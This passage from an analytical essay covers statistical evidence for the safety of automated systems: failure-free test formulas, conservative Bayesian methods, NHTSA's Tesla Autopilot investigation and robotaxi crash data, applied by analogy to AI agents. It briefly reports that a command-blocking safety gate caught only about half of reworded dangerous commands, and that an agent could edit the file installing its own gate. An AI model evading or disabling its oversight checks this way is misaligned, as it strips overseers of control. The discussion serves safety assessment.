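Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes that trials are independent, that the software and its surroundings don't change, and that someone notices every failure. An agent's trials aren't independent when one mistake leads to others. Copies of the same model also share blind spots, so a thousand copies doing similar work provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated systems would. Taneja and Weber treat their approval counts as minimums partly for this reason.

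An agent's failures are also easier to miss than a road death. If only one serious failure in ten is detected, the bound after n actions with no detected failures is 30/n, and the agent with a million clean actions could have 300 failures a day. Supervision hides failures too, and counting the reviewer's corrections reveals only some of them. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes promoting agents one skill at a time, warns that a low rate of corrections can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

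Phil Koopman, who has written two books on the safety of automated vehicles, thinks the RAND paper is dated. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he listed five threats to any such calculation.

He starts with software updates, each of which may make earlier experience irrelevant. The same is true of agents, which developers can change without the user knowing. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines when old logs can predict the effect of a change, such as a stricter safety gate. The logs are reliable only if everything else stays the same, so an undeclared change to a tool, or to the model behind a fixed name, makes them unreliable.

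Agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, because developers can rerun them from a saved state. In the *AGENT-RISK* experiment, the researchers could not tell from 7,200 logged runs whether either of two new gates was acceptable, because the gates refused risky commands and let the agent try again, and the old logs contained no refusals. When they restored the saved states and reran only the blocked runs, they reached the same decisions as a live test with about half as many calls to the agent.

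Koopman's next threat is continual change in the surroundings. An agent's surroundings can change completely when its user opens a different repository or connects it to an email account. Nearly half the agent actions in Anthropic's study were for software engineering. A clean record mostly from such work is weak evidence that an agent will handle payments safely.

The human baseline also varies a lot and is hard to establish. In RAND's figures, the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the failure-free test would take 173 million miles against the 1994 rate and 275 million against the 2013 rate. The benchmark also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Most of what agents do has no comparable baseline. For example, there are no national statistics on how often programmers delete the wrong database. Users can set their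 own tolerance instead, as Taneja and Weber propose, but they have to justify the number.

Koopman also warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for instance by comparing driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes hard ones. Agent developers could similarly make their failure rates look better by including harmless actions in the count. If one of an agent's 10,000 deletions is harmful, it has a poor record on deletions, but counting 990,000 harmless file reads as well lowers its rate to one failure per million actions.

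The last threat he lists is that safety involves more than the overall failure rate. He mentions negligent driving and the transfer of risk between groups of people. An agent might halve its user's mistakes but shift the remaining ones onto the user's customers, who never agreed to deal with an agent. The formula gives the same result for this as for a plain improvement.

Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but he still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a record is too short even when every assumption holds, the claim based on it must be overoptimistic, so the calculation is better for rejecting claims than for establishing them. For example, a developer who cites 10,000 clean actions as proof of less than one failure per million has a record 300 times too short, even if the system never changes and no failures are hidden.

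### Starting with evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone and would need other evidence too. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had reached a similar conclusion about airliners in 1993. They argued that the test flying manufacturers could do before certification added almost nothing to their confidence that an airliner would have no more than one accident per billion flight hours.

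*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) later used conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much prior confidence could reduce the driving needed. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which engineers can seldom justify in full.

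The conservative version needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car has met its design target. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. When the record shows no deaths, the worst case is that a car that missed its target is only just worse than the claim allows, because that is very hard to detect by driving.

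In their example, the target is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim is the more modest one that the car is at least as safe as they are. Someone with 90% confidence in the target starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim means reaching odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. The miles needed are roughly

n = ln(required odds / starting odds) / (p − ε),

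where p is the death rate in the claim and ε is the target rate. This gives 69 million miles without a death. Someone with only 10% confidence in the target starts at 1 to 9, has to multiply the odds by 171, and needs 476 million miles. RAND's 275 million lies between the two, although its 95% has a different meaning, since it describes how a bad car would fare in the test rather than the probability that this car is good. Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote, though it has driven much further since.

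The same formula works for an agent. Suppose its developer wants to claim no more than one serious failure per million actions, and is already 90% confident that the rate is below one per 100 million. The agent would then need about 755,000 actions without a serious failure, compared with 3 million under RAND's formula. If the developer started out only 10% confident, the agent would need 5.2 million.

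So the method depends on whether the developer can defend the 90%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues would base that figure partly on how similar systems turned out, and partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as a backup that only has to bring the car to a safe stop. The closest equivalent for an agent is a restriction outside the model. For example, an agent without the password to the live database can't delete the tables in it, even if it misreads its instructions.

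A gate that has to recognise dangerous commands deserves much less confidence. Taneja and Weber rewrote such commands using eight techniques that didn't change what the commands did, and their own gate recognised an average of 52% of the rewritten commands across the techniques. They also acknowledge that an agent that can run commands on the same machine could edit the configuration file that installs the gate.

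Tests of the model itself could add some confidence. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, including prompts that nearly always got a safe one. They then used the riskiest prompts in a small sample to predict the highest risk from any prompt in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts assume that people will give the model the same kinds of prompts as in the test.

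In its basic form, conservative Bayesian inference still treats trials as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed. Assessors also need data that distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, assessors can be dangerously optimistic even when they try to be cautious. An agent log that lists "errors" without separating needless questions from harmful actions has the same problem.

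Under this method, a failure during testing greatly increases the miles needed. After a single death, a company with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to claim a death rate a little over a third of the human one. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts with every failure rate equally likely requires 1.15 billion. No amount of driving without failures can support a claim better than the design target, because the assessor had no prior grounds for believing the death rate was lower than that.

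The method can also carry evidence over from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% confident, the new version must drive another 19 million miles, and if it is 80% confident, 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million the old version needed because the company began with strong confidence that the old version would meet its design target, and it is less confident that the new one is no worse. A developer who replaces an agent's model would need a very good reason to start with nearly 99% confidence that the new model is no worse.

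*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Bishop and others called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation adds to the evidence. Bishop and others regard some version of this as inevitable because early safety claims have a real chance of being wrong, and they use conservative Bayesian bounds to limit the risk at each stage. Starting small helps even under the simple 3/n bound. After a million actions without a serious failure, we would expect at most about one serious failure every three days if the agent is limited to 100,000 actions a day, but up to 30 a day if it takes 10 million.

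## Tesla Autopilot and drivers who stopped watching

A crash-free mile in a Level 2 car depends on both the software and a driver who is there to catch its mistakes. If the driver stops watching, the car may still go thousands of miles before anything goes wrong. Tesla's Autopilot is probably the best-documented case, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, spent more than two and a half years studying what drivers did in the seconds before they crashed.

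### How Autopilot divided the driving

Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and slowed the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Tesla classed the combination as Level 2, so the driver had to watch the road throughout. The driver is "the operator of the vehicle" and must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to wording that the trade site AutoInformed reproduced.

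The car monitored drivers mainly by sensing the small turning forces that a hand puts on the steering wheel. Tesla used a hand on the wheel as a sign that the driver was watching. If the car detected no force for a while, it showed a message and then sounded a chime. During its investigation, NHTSA wrote to Tesla with concerns about a setting that let people drive for extended periods without being prompted to touch the wheel.

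Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping with the steering. It resisted small corrections, and Autosteer switched off if the driver turned the wheel harder. Cruise control could stay on, so the car might hold its speed while nobody steered.

### The 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its inquiry in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at earlier collisions. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22002. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, covers 956 crashes up to 30 August 2023.

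Investigators set aside 489 of the 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) lists 165 where another vehicle was at fault, 131 with too little information, and 81 that were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully engaged. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 feature, and 37 were labeled "other". Investigators sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

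| Group | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | The front of the Tesla hit something in its path, although an attentive driver had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe |
| Low traction | 145 | The car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road, and left the road |
| Inadvertent disengagement | 111 | The driver apparently switched Autosteer off without meaning to, and the car left the road |

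Thirteen of the frontal collisions were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable driver misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these cases, including 19 where it would have been visible for at least ten. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers about 500 feet in five seconds. Yet among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

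In eight of the 109 cases, the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, so even an attentive driver might have reduced the damage but not avoided the collision. It would be wrong to call all 211 collisions avoidable.

The inadvertent disengagements were a different kind of failure. NHTSA examined 55 of them in detail. In 43, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver's steering overrode Autosteer, so a driver who believed the car was still steering would have had very little time to notice that it wasn't.

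These counts don't give a crash rate. Tesla's cars mostly sent automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device fired, and airbags fired in only 18% of the crashes US police reported in 2021. The review also omits every driver who saw a hazard and braked in time. So it can't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, or what share of its users had stopped watching. But it is good evidence of how supervision failed when it did, because investigators could compare what was visible with what the driver did.

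### Hands on the wheel

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), published two years before the investigation closed, examined 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact.

NHTSA had more detailed data for 11 of these crashes. In all 11, the car recorded the driver's hands on the wheel before the collision, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the final minute. Four gave none at all after the driver last switched Autopilot on.

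The agency found something similar in a wider set of crashes, where 37 of 43 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second before impact. This is weaker evidence, because a driver who looks up just before a crash may grab the wheel.

By Tesla's measure, most of the 11 drivers were supervising properly, and a review of their attention records a minute before each crash would have found almost nothing to worry about. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had questioned Waymo's disengagement counts, told Krisher (2022), in *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious*, that hand position is no indication of whether a driver can respond. He thought cameras that track a driver's eyes were imperfect too, since people can look at the road without taking it in.

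### Why NHTSA blamed the design

NHTSA traced the crashes to a mismatch in Autopilot's design. The system was easy to switch on and did enough of the driving to encourage drivers to trust it, but its checks that they were paying attention were weak. The agency wrote that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

Autopilot also had weak checks on where people used it. In about a quarter of the 106 crashes that NHTSA could assess by 2022, the main factor appeared to be conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as rain, snow or roads other than limited-access highways. At Level 2, SAE's standard leaves the driver to judge whether conditions are suitable, but Krisher reported that other carmakers restricted their systems to divided highways.

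NHTSA compared Tesla with other carmakers and called it an "industry outlier". One objection is that Tesla collected crash data automatically, while most of its rivals waited for customers to file claims, so Tesla's totals would have been higher anyway. NHTSA replied that this didn't fully explain the difference, and that it had considered how the crashes happened as well as how many there were. Its evidence supports its finding about Tesla's design better than it supports any ranking of carmakers by safety.

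The other systems NHTSA tested let drivers adjust the steering, then resumed lane centring on their own. This difference may matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations. People who buy different cars may also differ in other ways, so the steering design might not explain all of this.

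The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had raised the same problem years earlier. Just Auto reported that, after one Tesla crash, the NTSB found that the design allowed "prolonged disengagement from the driving task".

Watching the driver's eyes hasn't solved the problem either. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving and uses a camera to monitor attention. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* documents two crashes in 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The crashes killed three people, and neither driver tried to brake. According to CBT News, the NTSB found that Ford's monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction. The NTSB called for better monitoring and federal performance standards, among other changes.

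### The recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot, and acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air software update. According to Hagerty's *NHTSA reins in Tesla's "Autosteer" system, recalls 2 million cars*, the update changed the visual alerts, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, and added checks for drivers who used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility could lose access to Autosteer.

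On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) for that inquiry cites 20 crashes after the update, none with a recorded injury. It also notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse that part.

NHTSA had also tested updated cars. With the cabin camera covered, the agency could find no difference between the original and updated software in how soon warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This is stronger evidence against the remedy than the 20 crashes, which are hard to interpret without a crash rate from before the recall.

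NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had applied the recall remedy to 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025. The figure doesn't show whether their drivers now watch the road more, which was the purpose of the recall. It is not clear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion on that.

Individual crash reports don't settle whether drivers had stopped watching. In September 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a 2024 Model Y had left an interstate in Missouri. Tesla's partly redacted filing confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but engagement alone doesn't show whether the driver was watching.

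### The name and Tesla's reply

NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" because it thought the name suggested that the driver was not in control. Other carmakers used words such as "assist" or "team" for their systems. California's DMV went further and brought a case accusing Tesla of misleading advertising.

The California DMV ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) quotes Tesla's claim that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

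Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already renamed its other driver-assistance feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026, Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada. Electrek (2026) noted that this steered owners towards the paid Full Self-Driving subscription.

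In February 2026 Tesla asked a California court to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla's lawyers wrote that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous", as quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). They also objected that the DMV had called no consumer witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor.

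Tesla customers have also sued over the company's self-driving claims. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reported that the buyers then asked the full court to reconsider. Their request concerns the standard for allowing a class action, not whether the advertising misled anyone.

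The Washington Times (2024) noted that Tesla has told owners for years that the car cannot drive itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. Tesla can fairly cite these warnings against the charge that it hid the driver's duties, but they are a weak response to NHTSA's finding, because a driver can know the rule and still stop watching. NHTSA held in 2022 that misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

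### People who knew they had to watch

Google had already learned that clear instructions might achieve little. In the autumn of 2012, it asked employees from outside its self-driving team to try its software on their commutes. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), which Google wrote before the project took that name, describes the trial. Volunteers drove a Lexus onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the software on.

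The people testing Google's semi-autonomous car had agreed to watch the road at all times. They also knew that Google was filming them and would take the car away if they broke the rules, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. Some texted anyway. One fell asleep while the car was going about 55 miles per hour, and Google shut the project down, Business Insider reported.

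John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said the filmed tests took place in 2013 and called the results "pretty scary". In Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, he said drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A driver who looks up at an alert has to work out where the other cars are and what they are doing before choosing a response. Google gave up on a product that needed driver supervision and concentrated on cars that could drive without it.

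The test included too few employees to estimate a rate of inattention, and Waymo benefits from a story that favours driverless cars. Still, it gives reason to doubt that better warnings would have been enough, because the volunteers knew the software was unfinished and that someone could check on them. Google called its system "AutoPilot", but the name seems unlikely to have misled the company's own employees about their duties.

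Training and pay don't guarantee attention either. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but its software never correctly classified her or predicted her path. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, had been looking at a phone.

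In its 2019 investigation, the NTSB blamed the driver's distraction but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Uber relied on drivers to make an unfinished system safe, but rarely used recordings from its in-car cameras to check whether they were following its rules. It had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Level 2 features could prevent more crashes than they cause, even though some drivers misuse them. For example, adaptive cruise control leaves longer gaps between cars, and lane centring might stop a tired driver from drifting off the road.

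IIHS (2024) looked for such a benefit in police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, had 62% fewer.

The extra improvement probably didn't come from the Level 2 system. It was just as large on low-speed roads, where drivers seldom use ProPILOT Assist, as on high-speed ones. The differences were greatest in the dark, and Rogues with the system were more likely to have good headlights. For BMWs, IIHS found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

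The study covered older cars and no Teslas, and IIHS couldn't tell whether drivers had the systems switched on when they crashed. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, the institute's current review, still reports no crash reduction from partial automation beyond what the crash avoidance features provide, although some studies of insurance claims have had mixed results. In June 2026, Jessica Jermakian, a senior IIHS researcher, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology".

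Carmakers can't yet point to crash data showing that partial automation improves safety, as they can for emergency braking. This isn't evidence that Level 2 features make cars more dangerous overall. Drivers may use them too little to affect crash totals, or the benefits may roughly offset the harm from inattention.

### Measuring the supervisor

A Level 2 system depends on the driver's attention as much as on its cameras, and drivers can become less attentive as the software improves. If a feature makes a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 miles and the driver fails to catch one mistake in 1,000, the car will crash about once every 5 million miles.

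Engineers then make the feature ten times better, so it makes a dangerous mistake once every 50,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year used to see one about every five months and now sees one about every four years. If that driver relaxes and starts missing one mistake in 50, the car will crash once every 2.5 million miles, twice as often as before the improvement. The improvement reduces crashes only if the driver misses fewer than one mistake in 100.

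The numbers are invented, but Mueller cites studies that make the mechanism plausible. Regular users of Level 2 systems often had a false sense of security, and some people who trusted the automation too much failed to intervene even when they could see the hazard. A long clean record gives drivers a reason to trust the system, which can lead them to supervise it less closely, even though their supervision helped produce that record.

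A company that relies on human supervision therefore needs to measure how often people catch mistakes, and to keep measuring after long periods without mistakes. Checking that drivers have their hands on the wheel or have completed training is a poor substitute. A carmaker could stage hazards on a closed track and count how many drivers respond in time. The developer of an AI agent could plant harmless errors among the agent's permission prompts to see whether users are approving actions by habit.

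Such tests have to be fairly large. By the failure-free formula, drivers would have to catch all of about 300 staged mistakes for a carmaker to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100.

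## Tesla's supervised miles as evidence for driverless cars

In May 2026, Tesla's customers passed 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), 3.7 billion of them in cities, Carscoops reported. The feature can change lanes, turn at junctions and follow a route almost anywhere, but it is a Level 2 system. Tesla reports far fewer serious crashes per mile with it than American drivers have on average. The company now also runs taxis with nobody on board to supervise, so it is possible to check how much could be learned from the supervised miles about driving without supervision.

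### Tesla's crash figures

By February 2026, Tesla had counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion supervised miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one per 5.3 million miles, about eight times the distance between major collisions in Tesla's human benchmark, which is one per 660,000 miles according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

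Tesla built the benchmark from federal data. It divided all the miles Americans drove by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one car needed towing. Tesla's own count consists mostly of crashes where an airbag or similar device fired. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that cars sometimes need towing when no airbag has fired, so the human count includes milder crashes. The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. When Koopman compared Tesla's November 2025 highway figures with those for newer Teslas driven by hand, the advantage shrank from 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

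He concludes that the figures are no use for judging safety, partly because drivers may choose easy miles for the system. Some of his objections don't apply to *Article 39*, the evidence Tesla compiled for European regulators. It compares supervised cars with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, on the same class of road. The supervised cars had 40% fewer major collisions on local streets and 69% fewer on arterial roads. But Tesla could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, so drivers may still have chosen easier miles for the system.

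Tesla attributes these low collision rates to the software and a monitored driver working together, and writes that safety "is not contingent on flawless performance". This is a reasonable defence of a Level 2 product, but because the figures include the driver's contribution, they can't on their own support removing the driver.

### The supervised-failure formula

Suppose that a failure is any mistake by the system that would cause a serious crash if nobody stepped in. Then:

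observed failure rate = the system's own failure rate × (1 − the share of failures the driver catches)

One serious crash in 5 million supervised miles could equally result from a system that fails every 50,000 miles with a driver who catches 99% of its failures, or from one that fails every 500,000 miles with a driver who catches 90%. Without a driver, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second.

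| Share of failures the driver catches | Miles per serious crash with the driver | Miles per serious crash without the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 million | 5 million |
| 50% | 5 million | 2.5 million |
| 90% | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 99% | 5 million | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | 5 million | 5,000 |

More supervised miles don't help to choose between these rows. They only make the observed collision rate more precise, and with 830 collisions its margin of error is already about 7%. RAND worried that test fleets would not drive far enough, but Tesla's customers have driven plenty of miles. The crash record doesn't show what share of the system's failures those drivers caught.

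The formula gives a threshold for that share. At one major collision per 5.3 million miles, the system alone would do worse than Tesla's human benchmark if drivers were catching more than about 88% of its failures. When the comparison is with manually driven Teslas, the threshold equals the reduction in major collisions that Tesla reports. On local streets, supervised cars had 40% fewer major collisions, so the system alone would do worse than a person in a similar car if drivers were catching more than 40% of its failures.

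Evidence that drivers are attentive therefore weakens the case for removing them. Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after the car warned the driver to pay attention. If drivers are that alert, they probably catch a large share of the software's failures, so the same number of crashes implies more failures. If many drivers have stopped watching, as some Autopilot users did, the software may be better than its crash record suggests.

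The formula leaves out crashes that the system didn't cause. Tesla counts collisions regardless of blame, and no supervisor can prevent every crash caused by someone else. If half of the major collisions were other people's fault, the 88% threshold would rise to about 93%. Drivers can also cause crashes by overriding the system, which couldn't happen in a car without a driver. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

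Drivers also catch some types of failure more often than others. A driver has time to stop a car that is creeping towards a railway crossing, but may have no time to correct a sudden swerve. Crashes under supervision could therefore come mostly from sudden failures, while a driverless car would also crash from slow ones that had almost never caused a crash before. In July 2025, an early passenger in Tesla's taxi service said that the employee on board had to intervene at a railway crossing (Fortune, 2025), a failure that would not appear in any count of crashes.

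### Telling the two systems apart

Tesla could replay its customers' takeovers in simulation, as Waymo did with its safety drivers, and count those that prevented a crash. Musk has internal data on disengagements, according to Fortune (2024), but Tesla had not published any at the time. Judging by data that owners volunteered, drivers had to intervene about every 125 miles. At that rate, about 1 takeover in 400 would have prevented a serious crash with the weaker system in the example, and about 1 in 4,000 with the stronger one. Even a complete count of takeovers could not distinguish the two systems unless it recorded which takeovers prevented a serious crash.

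Researchers could directly measure how often drivers catch the car's mistakes by staging mistakes on a closed track. In 100 trials, drivers who catch 90% would miss about ten, and drivers who catch 99% would miss about one. But people in an experiment are likely to be more alert than a commuter who hasn't had to intervene for weeks.

Another option is to grade the system without using crash data. Tesla ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test covered one encounter, such as a traffic light or crosswalk. Tesla reported no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. On roundabouts, the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests, which leaves about 77 failures that Tesla did not consider safety-critical.

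These results are more relevant to driverless operation than the customer crash rate, because they concern what the software did. But they don't cover enough driving. By the 3/n rule, 230,000 tests without a critical event rule out a rate higher than about one in 77,000 encounters. If a city mile contains five such encounters, that limit is about one critical failure per 15,000 miles, and both systems in the example fail less often than that.

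Driving without a supervisor would quickly distinguish the two systems. In a million driverless miles, the weaker one would have about 20 serious crashes and the stronger one about two. But the test would endanger the public, so a company would need other evidence before starting.

### Training data and proof

Musk set his best-known mileage target in January 2026, when he said that safe driving without supervision needed about 10 billion miles of "training data". He was replying to a discussion of whether Nvidia, the chipmaker, could catch up with Tesla, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Electrek notes an earlier target of 6 billion miles.

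Tesla has a good case that supervised miles are useful for training. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once every 10 million miles. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would encounter it about twice a year. Tesla's customers, who were driving about 29 million miles a day by late April, would encounter it about three times a day. *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026), the enthusiast site Tesla North's account of an earnings call, reports that Tesla was relying mainly on these customers to refine the system.

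A takeover can be valuable for training because it marks a place where the driver thought the software was going wrong. Engineers can use the recording even if they don't know what share of failures drivers catch. But the same takeover is a problem when supervised miles are used to prove that the car is safe without a driver, because it may have prevented a crash that would otherwise be in the record.

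Ten billion miles may or may not be enough to train a safe driverless system, but someone would still have to test the resulting system. Tesla passed Musk's figure in May and kept its customers' cars at Level 2. Its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, advertises "7x fewer" major and minor collisions and warns that the feature doesn't replace the driver.

### The robotaxi service

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. The monitor sat in the passenger seat instead of behind the wheel, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*. Because of this arrangement, Tesla had to report crashes to NHTSA under the rules for automated driving systems. It reported 14 in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in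 First Eight Months* (2026).

Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the company, lists 43 robotaxi crashes from the federal reports up to September, 19 with monitors and 24 without.

| Period | Person on board to supervise | Miles | Reported crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
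| First eight months of service | Yes | About 800,000 | 14 | About 57,000 |
| January to September 2026 | No | Nearly 2 million | 24 | About 80,000 |

The federal reports include minor scrapes, so these rates are not comparable with the figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles. The rates are more comparable with each other, and they show no jump in crashes after the monitors left. The monitors may have prevented few crashes of this kind, or the software may have improved enough to make up for their absence.

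Tesla's mileage figures suggest that driverless crashes grew more slowly than mileage, although Motorhead argues the opposite. Motorhead points to nine crashes in August and six in September, up from three a month from May to July. But *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the driverless fleet had covered about 380,000 miles by late July and passed a million by early September. That is roughly one crash per 40,000 to 50,000 miles through July and one per 100,000 in August and September. With so few crashes, part of the improvement could be luck.

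In July, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). He must not have counted the crashes that Tesla reported for May and June as notable. Even a perfect record over that distance would have been weak evidence, because by Tesla's own benchmark a human driver had about a 56% chance of covering it without a major collision. The website Live in the Future used a different benchmark and calculated 35%.

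By October the evidence was stronger. According to an AI-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covered 3.1 million miles in seven cities, with no injuries or airbag deployments. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. If the airbag estimate is right, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had only about a 2% chance of no airbag deployments.

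A few million driverless miles can provide evidence that 10 billion supervised miles could not. Over about 3.1 million miles, a system that had a serious crash every 50,000 miles would have about 62, and one that had a serious crash every 500,000 miles would have about six. A record with no airbag deployments would rule out the first rate and suggest that the true rate is lower than even the second, at least for the robotaxi version of the software on the roads where it runs.

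That conclusion depends on Tesla's count, which may not be reliable. The seven cities include some in California, where Motorhead says Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides, so a person may have supervised some of the miles. A federal report from September also casts doubt on the claim of no injuries. A passenger alleged that they had sought medical care after a robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

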